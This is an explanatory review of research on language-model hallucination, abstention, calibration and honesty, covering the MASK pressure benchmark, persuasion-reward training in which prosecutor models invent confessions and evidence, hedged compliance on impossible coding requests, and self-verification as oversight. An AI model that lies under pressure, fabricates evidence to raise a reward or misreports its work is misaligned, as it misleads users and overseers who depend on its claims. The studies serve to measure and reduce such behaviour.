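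The newer model made far fewer errors than the older one while giving about as many right answers, which fits the idea that training can reward guessing over abstaining. But the models differ in more than how often they abstain, and OpenAI doesn't say which change in training reduced the errors.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone, but it also gave more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were about as likely to be wrong as right.

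Other kinds of confabulation, by contrast, became less common. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented the contents of files and earlier messages much less often than previous models. It also falsely claimed to have finished a task less often. Different parts of training may therefore affect how readily a model guesses at facts and how readily it invents the contents of a file.

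*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 70.2% on a revised version of SimpleQA. The model gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate of the models compared, on questions in 12 languages drawn from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language.

In August 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu gave 14 models the same 3,000 questions, without web search or reasoning before the answer (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*). The questions fell into four equal groups: invented people, places, works and ideas; events after the models' training data ended; real but obscure facts; and values that the researchers had deleted from a document. The table shows six of the models.

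| Model | Abstained or hedged | Wrong, with no hedge | Right, with no hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 9% |

Claude 5 Sonnet gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5.4-mini and about a quarter as many wrong ones, so its caution lost it few right answers here. But the test favors caution, because half of the questions had no answer that the model could have known, and a model that declined everything would have made no errors. Software classified the replies, and the differences between models were smaller when two people classified a sample.

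Weak reading ability can't easily explain the errors on the altered documents, because the models found the missing values almost every time when Şenol's team put them back. Claude 5 Sonnet gave more right answers than either Haiku model and still made few errors, so the most cautious models weren't simply the ones that knew the least.

### Does leaderboard scoring determine how models behave?

A benchmark measures a finished model without changing its parameters. Right-or-wrong scoring can therefore cause confabulation only if it influences training, perhaps because developers keep the training methods that raise scores or use similar scoring as a reward. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not how much of any model's guessing those tests cause. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they encourage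 developers to build models that guess.

The results of Şenol and colleagues count against the claim that public leaderboards alone explain why models guess. Companies compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models gave unhedged false answers to between 11% and 65% of the questions. All four Claude models were more cautious than the other ten. A company's own choices therefore seem to matter a great deal. Leaderboards could still reward guessing by every company's models, while some companies train against it.

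The refusals of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 3B, described in the previous section, support this interpretation. They suggest that later training can teach models to abstain, though they don't show how often the same models would have guessed if they had been trained with a different reward.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one rewarded only for right answers and the other also penalized for wrong ones. If the penalty mainly changes the model's willingness to answer, the second copy should give fewer false answers without giving more right ones. Kalai and colleagues cite work on rewards that go beyond right or wrong, but they did no such training themselves, so their explanation of later training is still an argument from incentives.

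The closest evidence comes from changing the prompt. When Kim and colleagues invited models to say "I don't know", persistent errors dropped, which suggests that some models already have enough information to abstain more often. But this doesn't show which rewards made the models answer without the invitation, and such an invitation didn't stop DeepSeek-V3 from guessing Kalai's birthday.

Better scoring also can't prevent errors that a model makes with high certainty, like some that Simhi and colleagues found, because the model would answer under almost any penalty for being wrong. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing on a test graded only right or wrong.

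### Can a model tell how confident it is?

A confidence target works only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Şenol and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer, then compared the ratings with how often the unhedged answers were correct. The average difference was 14 percentage points for Claude 5 Sonnet, 37 for GPT-5.4-mini and 74 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's stated confidence would therefore be a poor basis for deciding when to answer.

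GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings were the second-best calibrated of the 14 models, but it was the second least likely to abstain. Across the models, better calibration didn't reliably go with more frequent abstention. Training a model to report its confidence accurately may therefore not be enough to make it abstain when its confidence is low.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. The researchers told the models to report 0 if they hadn't given an answer, but the models did so after 7% to 80% of their abstentions, with a median of 36%. Claude 5 Sonnet often reported 95% or more after abstaining, perhaps to express confidence in its decision to abstain, so that number can't be read as the chance that an answer was right.

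Kalai and colleagues avoid some of these problems because, under their proposal, the model only has to answer or decline, without stating its confidence as a number. Testers can then compare how often it is right and wrong at different confidence targets. OpenAI adds that judging one's confidence can take much less computation than finding the answer. For example, a small model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that can read some has to work out whether it can read enough to answer.

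That example is easy because the language itself shows that the model can't answer. Cases of partial knowledge are harder, such as when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with the wrong paper.

### What users lose when a model abstains

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. With a target of 0.75, a well-calibrated model withholds every answer it is 60% sure of, and about 60 out of every 100 of those would have been right. That may be sensible for the dose of a medicine, but it makes less sense for someone who wants the likely title of a half-remembered film and can check it in seconds.

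Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, which depends on the problem, the use and the user. They use stated targets instead because they think estimating that harm for every question is impractical. A benchmark with several targets can measure how well a model adapts to them, but the company still has to choose how cautious the model should be when a user sets no target.

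Abstaining can also hide a model's stored knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled many facts only after thinking, so a model that says "I don't know" too early may miss an answer it could have reached. Penalizing wrong answers encourages abstaining but doesn't improve recall. When low confidence comes from failed recall, it would be better for the model to think further or search, and to abstain only if that fails.

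A model can often give a useful answer without guessing or refusing. Someone who asks for Kalai's birthday might be satisfied with "sometime in autumn", which is true but less specific than a date. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out such answers, along with hedged answers and requests for clarification. A scoring system that gave "sometime in autumn" the same zero as "I don't know" would not reward the extra information.

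## Do models state claims that they judge to be false?

When DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday, it probably hadn't learned the correct date. Other false statements look more like lies, because the model that makes them reliably gives the true answer when nothing in the prompt favors the false one. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will accept it as true.

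A claim that contradicts a later verdict isn't necessarily a lie in this sense. GPT-4's false factors of 10733, for example, may have followed from its opening "No". To distinguish dishonesty from error, an experiment has to show that the model had a settled answer and that an incentive led it to give a different one. It is much harder to show that the settled answer was active at all while the model wrote the false claim.

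### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a simple factual question, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each one, a person wrote a "pressure prompt" describing a realistic situation where a false statement would serve some goal, such as having to write a press statement that protects a company. The researchers left out matters of opinion and prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because a model could reasonably change its answer in response to such evidence.

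According to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the *MASK* benchmark, the tester first asks the model a direct question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the three answers agree, the tester asks two related questions. The model counts as having a belief only if all the answers are consistent.

The model also receives the pressure prompt, and another language model records the statement, *S*, which is the version of the proposition that the reply asserts. The reply counts as honest if *S* matches the model's belief, *B*, and as a lie if it differs. Evasive replies and cases without a stable belief form a separate group. Accuracy measures whether *B* matches the truth.

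A model that wrongly puts the poverty rate below 5%, and repeats this under pressure, is therefore inaccurate but honest. If it said under pressure that the rate was above 5%, the statement would be true but count as a lie.

### How often models contradicted their neutral answers

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. These are the results for five of them.

| Model | Share of examples counted as lies |
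|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

No model in the paper's main comparison gave plainly honest answers in more than 46% of cases. These rates are weak evidence of how honest models are in ordinary use, because the people who wrote the pressure prompts were trying to make several existing models lie. The automated scoring also agreed with human labels only 86.4% of the time.

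Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score is the share of examples that don't count as lies, so it includes evasive replies and examples where the model has no stable belief. This favors models with inconsistent answers. Suppose one model has a stable belief in 50 of 100 examples and contradicts it in 25, while another has a stable belief in 90 and contradicts it in 36. The second model contradicts its beliefs less often (40% of the time, compared with 50%) but has a lower honesty score (64%, compared with 75%).

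Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so this effect probably accounts for some of the downward trend. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter proposed a score that would compare only honest answers and lies. The researchers replied that one of their appendices leaves out examples where the model has no belief, though it keeps evasive replies.

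Honesty scores vary too much among newer models to show a single trend. On 500 private examples, Scale Labs gives Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking an honesty score of 95%, compared with 56% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thinking alone doesn't explain the difference. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored lower at high reasoning effort (47%) than at low (50%).

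*Honesty & Hallucinations* gives rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that ask for false claims when it judges the claims to be low-harm.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews an independent test of seven newer models. Most fit the original downward trend in honesty or fell below it, but two were far more honest than their training computation would predict. A company's choices in later training are a likely reason for such differences. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that another xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty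 rate of 71.9%, although the company had set a limit of 50% the week before.

Instructions can also make a model lie less. When Ren and colleagues told Llama 2 7B to be honest and truthful, its honesty score rose by 12.2%. The instruction supplied no facts, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the lies it prevented.

### Training a model to win convictions

MASK tests finished models, so it can't show what in their training led them to assert falsehoods under pressure. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested one possible cause by training models to persuade, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence. A larger model played the juror and couldn't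 see the list.

In each of three rounds, the prosecutor made an argument and the juror stated a probability of guilt. The reward was

reward = final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × score for using the right format

This reward does not depend on whether the argument is true. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present", but the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented exhibit could work as well as a real one.

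Wei and colleagues trained the models for 100 steps on 1,121 trials and tested them on 100 other trials. The "stubborn" juror started at a 10% probability of guilt. After training, the average rise in that probability grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for the 4B model and from 37 to 86 for the 8B model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. A claim counted as fabricated if it added a specific, checkable detail, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

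In one trial from before the First World War, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and mentioned that there was no eyewitness or confession. The 4B model then presented a handwritten note from one of the defendants: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also presented surveillance video from a pub, although surveillance video did not exist at the time.

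The model wrote out its reasoning before each argument. Here it identified the gap in the case and then described the note as something found in the back room, without calling it an invention. In a forgery trial, the 8B model proposed "a bank record or receipt" in its reasoning and later "a tape recording or a confession". These read like ideas for helpful evidence, not descriptions of evidence on the list. Neither passage is enough to tell whether the model recognized that it was making things up.

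Missing knowledge can't explain these fabrications, because all the real evidence was in the prompt. The increase must come from the training, and the reward is an obvious reason for it. In a separate analysis of 8,800 conversations, fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief, even after adjusting for the strength of the case. Logical argument was also associated with a rise, so honest persuasion could earn rewards too.

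### Could the models recognize their own fabrications?

Wei and colleagues classify a fabrication as deception if the model recognizes that the evidence doesn't support it, and as hallucination if the model doesn't. To distinguish the cases, they asked the models to judge fabricated claims in two ways.

The "direct ask" probe shows the model the case, the evidence and one claim, and asks whether the claim is a true fact about the case. The "in-role" probe replays the trial up to the moment before the model made the claim. The judge then interrupts with the same question and requires a truthful answer for the court record. (These probes are questions, unlike the classifiers that other researchers trained on activations.)

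The researchers collected sets of 100 fabricated claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end. They then had the versions from all three stages judge every set, and measured how often each version accepted a fabrication as true. This design separates changes in the claims from changes in the model that judges them, and three patterns emerged:

- Any given version accepted fewer of the fabrications that came from later in training. The later inventions were easier to spot.
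- Later versions accepted more of the fabrications in any given set.
- All versions accepted more fabrications in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications weren't deliberate, because the models failed to recognize them even outside the trial. This is a reasonable reading of the direct questions, but the probes contained only fabrications, with no real evidence as a control, so they can't measure a false-alarm rate. Training a model to assert that everything supports its case might only make it more likely to answer "True". It would then accept more fabrications without becoming worse at telling them apart from real evidence.

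The in-role errors are even harder to interpret. A model that would mislead the juror to win might also lie to the judge for the same reason, so a wrong answer in court isn't good evidence of an honest mistake. The difference between the two probes shows that the role affects the verdict, but not whether it changes what the model recognizes or what the model is willing to report.

Some of the claims may also have been poor tests. In one example, from a trial about a man shot during a ghost scare in 1804, the model has to judge the statement that no one reported seeing a phantom on the night in question. The instructions for finding fabrications exclude statements about what nobody saw.

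### Training recognition and behavior separately

If the models fabricated because they couldn't recognize fabrications, teaching them to recognize fabrications should have reduced the problem. Wei and colleagues tried this by adding practice at judging claims to the persuasion training. In other runs, they left out this practice and instead subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy the model used. The 11 kinds included fabrication, misrepresentation, threats and telling the juror what to believe.

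| Added to persuasion training | Recognition of fabrications | Misaligned strategies per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at judging claims | Rose to near-perfect | Almost the same as without the practice |
| Penalty for misaligned strategies | No significant improvement | Fell by 57% (4B) and 55% (8B) |

This is the study's best evidence that recognition and behavior can change independently. A model can learn to label fabrications correctly and still use misaligned strategies, or learn to use fewer of those strategies without getting better at labelling.

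However, the recognition test was weak. The practice set contained four kinds of claim in equal numbers: the models' own fabrications, real evidence, paraphrased real evidence, and real evidence with one detail changed. The fabrications averaged under 10 words, and the other three kinds 32 to 35. Since nearly all the short claims were false, a model could learn to reject anything short. The final test used only the models' own fabrications, so a model could have passed by following this rule or by rejecting everything. Adding short true claims to the test would show whether the models had learned to compare a claim with the evidence.

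The measure of behavior also covers more than fabrication. The penalty mainly reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, and had less effect on fabrication and other distortions. This may be partly because a model that fabricated lost 0.3 whether it invented one thing or six. An invented confession that raised the juror's belief from 45% to 80% would still have gained the model 0.05 after the penalty.

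The penalty also made the models less persuasive. Over 200 steps, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27% for the 4B model and 26% for the 8B model. The best compromise came from first training the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, then applying the penalty.

Instructions had much less effect than penalties. Wei and colleagues gave some models a list of 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies. Before persuasion training, the list reduced misaligned strategies by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model, but the models soon returned to these strategies once training rewarded only persuasion. In some cases, the model correctly named the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them in its argument.

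The experiments used small models and a simulated juror. A 14-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the results may not carry over to the largest models or to human jurors.

### Flagging an impossible request, then answering it

Models can also write a warning and then ignore it when they aren't rewarded for persuading anyone. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a software package that doesn't exist. The study also included 91 similar requests that were possible, to check whether the models refused too much.

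The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the other replies solved the problem legitimately, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused a possible request only once in 1,547 attempts. When a request named an invented package, dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip for it.

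Of the replies with baseless code, 66% contained no warning. In another 19%, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues call this "hedged compliance". The stated doubt means this isn't confabulation, nor is it a straightforward lie, since the user can read the warning.

Hedged compliance made up 4% of the baseless replies from the two oldest models, but 29% of those from the three best-performing models. Dasu and colleagues interpret this as models first learning to notice that a request is suspect, and later learning to act on what they notice.

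As a share of all impossible requests, hedged compliance rose from about 3.5% for the two oldest models to about 8% for the three best, while refusals rose from 4% to 58%. The old and new models therefore differ mostly in how often they refuse. The comparison is also across different models, not stages in one model's training, and the judge's labels for hedged compliance agreed with human labels only 67% of the time. The two stages are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

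The replies without a warning are harder to classify. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of the requests that named invented, correctly spelled packages as if they were from npm, a large collection of JavaScript software. Greater model size helped much more with impossible algorithms than with invented packages. This is consistent with models not knowing which packages exist, since they can't deduce that the way they can work out that an algorithm is impossible.

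Models also wrote baseless code more often when the request presented the task as internal documentation (64%) than when it came from someone learning the language (43%). Each request appeared with only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. If the wording does have an effect, making a request sound routine makes a model less likely to question it.

### What would make a false claim "knowing"?

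xAI defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", and uses MASK to measure it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) keeps this definition with a modified version of the test. But MASK's neutral answer comes from a separate conversation. It shows what the model says when someone asks, not whether that answer was active while the model wrote the false claim.

Even without pressure, models sometimes get facts wrong that they normally answer correctly. The small models that Simhi and colleagues tested did this on 4% to 12% of questions when told to be truthful. Some of MASK's "lies" could be such errors. They are unlikely to account for lying rates of 27% to 63%, although the comparison is rough because the models and questions were different. A better control would give the model the same scenario without the incentive to lie.

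About a quarter of the MASK examples avoid part of this problem by putting the true facts in the system prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. Hedged compliance comes closer still to a knowing falsehood, since the model expresses doubt in its reply before giving the code. The reasoning of Wei's prosecutors is weaker evidence, because a model can write that fabrication is forbidden without recognizing that a particular note is a fabrication.

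Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after it had responded to a pressure prompt, whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clearly honest or dishonest cases. This agreement supports the labels, but it doesn't show what happened while the model was writing its first response, because GPT-4o could have reread its statement and judged it afresh.

A probe trained on activations could test this more directly. If the probe classified a false statement as incorrect while a model was writing it under pressure, but classified ordinary mistakes as correct, the judgment that the statement was false would at least have been present in the activations as the model wrote. Researchers could then change the activations to see whether that judgment affects what the model writes. Yang and Jia's results suggest that a probe would usually classify ordinary wrong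 answers as correct, but they did not ask their questions under pressure.

Even if a model's judgment that a claim is false is active while it writes the claim, its intent is still an open question. MASK builds intent into its scenarios instead of testing for it. In most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts directly ask the model to take a false position, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. A model that complies may be following instructions or playing a role. A false press statement can mislead its reader whatever the model's intent, but the remedy may depend on that intent.

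### Is "belief" the right word?

Ren and colleagues argue that models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, because they use the same fact in many situations. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. They also cite interpretability research, including a study of a model trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board. Larger models answer related questions more consistently, which suggests that something stable underlies their answers.

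The word "belief" is also useful because, without something like it, a test can't distinguish a model that has the facts wrong from one that has them right but generates false claims anyway, and the two problems need different corrections.

However, MASK treats consistent answers to neutral questions as beliefs, and those answers are still responses to prompts. Models can also hold information in ways that don't fit the ordinary idea of belief well. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained accepted both the old and the new answer to the same question. Those that Lin and colleagues trained could often produce a name from a description but not pick it from a list. If a person did this, it would be hard to say which answer they believed.

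Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and avoid much of it by excluding cases where the model's answers are inconsistent. In the remaining cases, "belief" is a reasonable shorthand for an answer that stays the same across neutral questions, and using the word does not imply that models believe things as people do. Saying that a model "knowingly" stated a falsehood is a stronger claim, because it concerns the moment when the model wrote it. If a model playing a prosecutor invents a note and then rejects it when asked directly, it has a belief about the note in MASK's sense, but it may never have checked the note against the evidence while arguing the case.

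## Can a model's checks of its own claims serve as oversight?

If a model playing a prosecutor invents a note, someone who only wants to keep the note from the juror has less need to know whether the model recognized that it was invented. They can ask the model about each of its claims separately and withhold the ones it rejects. This works as oversight only if the model rejects most of its false claims and few of its true ones.

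### Checking an answer claim by claim

The experiments described so far suggest the following procedure:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. "He attended the University of Pennsylvania" becomes "John P. Hale attended the University of Pennsylvania".
2. Put each claim in a fresh context, without the answer it came from.
3. Ask an open question ("Which college did John P. Hale attend?") as well as a yes-or-no one, because a model with a bias towards "yes" can't pass an open question just by agreeing.
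4. Ask several times and compare the replies.
5. Ask the same kinds of question about claims of known truth, measure the detection and false-alarm rates, and choose a cut-off that suits the purpose.

The last step takes the most work. The known falsehoods should be errors the model made itself, since falsehoods written by an experimenter are often easier to reject. The test also needs many true claims. If a model wrongly rejects 2 out of 100 true claims, its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%.

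*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a partial test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A model separately judges two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one, so the share of false claims it accepts is at least the share of pairs in which it accepts both claims. The test can't detect an error when the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those verdicts are consistent.

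Two methods from 2023 are early versions of parts of this procedure. One of them, *SelfCheckGPT*, has a model answer the same prompt several times and measures how well the original answer agrees with the others. It needs no database and no access to the model's activations. Using articles that GPT-3 wrote, the paper tests five ways of comparing the answers, including matching short word sequences and asking a language model.

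Later results for this method vary widely. Researchers usually report them as AUROC, the area under the curve from earlier sections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 200 trivia questions, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports 0.72 for a small Llama model and 0.86 for a small Qwen model, while a simple comparison of word sequences scored 0.84 and 0.87 respectively. The two models answered only 12 and 5 of the questions correctly, so these differences could easily be due to chance. On questions about medical images, *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports scores from 0.43 to 0.76, with four of the five models at 0.56 or below. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to individual facts.

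Comparing a model's answers to the same question can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. *SAC3* (2023) therefore adds differently worded questions and a second model to the comparison. In its example, a model wrongly answers that 3691 isn't prime because it is divisible by 7 and 19. The same model correctly answers that 3691 is prime when the question is reworded, and so does the second model.

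The other early method, from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), has the model draft an answer, write questions to test it, answer those questions and revise the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt, which is close to using a fresh context. All the answers still come from the same parameters. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method can therefore confirm a wrong answer, and adds a search of outside documents.

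### How many of the flagged claims are false?

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims. The experiment gave no rate for true claims wrongly rejected, so this example assumes 10%. At these rates, GPT-4 would flag 87 false claims and 90 true ones. Only 49% of the 177 flags would be correct, and 13 false claims would go unflagged.

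If *b* is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are right is

*b*D ÷ [*b*D + (1 − *b*)F]

The table keeps the detection rate at 87% and varies the other two numbers.

| False claims per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Claims flagged | Flags that are right | Falsehoods that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 177 | 49% | 13 |
| 100 | 2% | 105 | 83% | 13 |
| 400 | 10% | 408 | 85% | 52 |
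| 10 | 10% | 108 | 8% | 1 |

Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% makes the flags far more reliable without catching any more falsehoods. As the last row shows, when a model improves until only 1% of its claims are false, 92% of the claims the same check flags are actually true. A reviewer may then start to ignore the check.

The check is still informative in the first case. Among the 823 claims that pass, 1.6% are false, compared with 10% of all claims. But a system that deleted every flagged claim would lose 90 true statements to remove 87 false ones, so it makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to check the claim further.

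*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar proportion from an audit of a medical system. Of 606 claims that an automated checker had rejected after comparing them with cardiology guidelines, only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The audit covered only rejected claims, so it can't show how many false claims the checker missed.

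### Two tests on models' own output

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models invent details about their users. Its benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about a user. For example, one user is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel. The model then does a personal task, such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's home.

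Claude Opus 4.7 judged 143,616 claims from 12 other models. It rated between 35% and 49% of each model's claims as having no support or resting only on a stereotype, such as a software engineer having a modern apartment. Such claims may be true, so the test measures whether models claim more than they have been told, not whether their claims are false. A person who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

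Each model also audited its own responses. Given the three facts and its response, it listed the claims it had made and labelled each as stated, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated. The models and the judge didn't always list the same claims, so Sun and colleagues compared whole responses. They used the judge's labels to split each model's responses at its median number of unsupported claims. AUROC here is the probability that the self-audit reports a larger share of unsupported claims for a response above the median than for one below it.

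The scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the 12 models scored at least 0.75. A developer could use such an audit to decide which of a model's responses to review first, but it would be a poor way to choose between models, as these five show.

| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% |
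| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 35% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58% | 43% |

Of the 12 models, Qwen3-8B reported the fewest unsupported claims in its own output but made the most. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, though with so few models the uncertainty ranges from −0.90 to +0.06. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims more strictly than others. Measuring each model's detection and false-alarm rates would correct for this.

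The same models were far more accurate when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts, with the judge finding only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Much of the invention therefore seems to come from the task, since a recommendation letter calls for achievements and the model has none to report. However, the error rate may also be low because a model asked for inferences can choose the safest ones.

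In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could catch objects it had invented in its own image captions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that accepts images, describe 500 photographs in detail. For each object that a caption mentioned but the photograph didn't contain, they asked the same model a direct question, such as "Is there a clock in the image?" If it answered "No", they removed the object from the caption. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

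These figures suggest that the model caught somewhat under 40% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest. If the captions mentioned 1,000 objects and 143 of them were invented, the model would have to reject about 55 of the 143 to bring the invented share down to 9.3%. The false-alarm rate is unknown because Chen and colleagues asked only about objects they already knew were invented. In practice, the model would also have to check the real objects, and would probably delete some of them.

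### Having the model correct its answer

Flagging a claim as false does not supply a correct replacement. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to solve a problem, review their solution for mistakes and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

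Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising. This prevents the model from changing a right answer, and on a multiple-choice test it would raise accuracy even if every revision were a guess. When Huang's team used the correct answers in this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions.

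Base rates help explain the losses. GPT-4 had solved 191 of the 200 problems, so a review could repair at most 9. If the review wrongly changed 10% of the correct solutions, it would spoil about 19.

Newer models can correct themselves when they have something definite to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. A second attempt removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94%.

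The same model gained little on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. When it reviewed its answers to multiple-choice questions, it corrected 11% of them but changed another 8.5% from right to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 11% to 13.5%. It did not reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Models often can't find the right answer even when told they are wrong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model told that it had made errors repaired 16.9% of them. Showing it exactly where each error was raised this only to 20.3%, so better detection alone would have left about four-fifths of the errors in place. When a model has never stored a fact, it lacks the information to correct a false claim about it and would do better to withdraw the claim.

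Repeated review has its own drawback. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models kept revising until they judged their answer correct. In later rounds, they flagged more of the wrong answers but recognized fewer of the right ones. The decline in recognizing right answers is partly a selection effect, because the right answers still under review are the ones the model has already failed to recognize.

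Training can make self-correction more common. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections, which reduced its blind spot for errors in its own replies by 76%. Such training helps with errors that the model could already correct in a user's message.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

Someone overseeing a model needs to know what is wrong with a claim as well as whether the model rates it as doubtful. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to summarize texts, judge whether a summary was flawed, and write critiques of its flaws. One critique was that a summary set in "a medieval kingdom" should have mentioned that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

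To compare these abilities, the researchers had a model write two answers and then picked one, using either the model's own score for flaws or its written critiques. When they used the critiques, human reviewers judged whether each one was valid and how serious the flaw was. The detection–critique gap is the difference in quality between the answers picked in these two ways.

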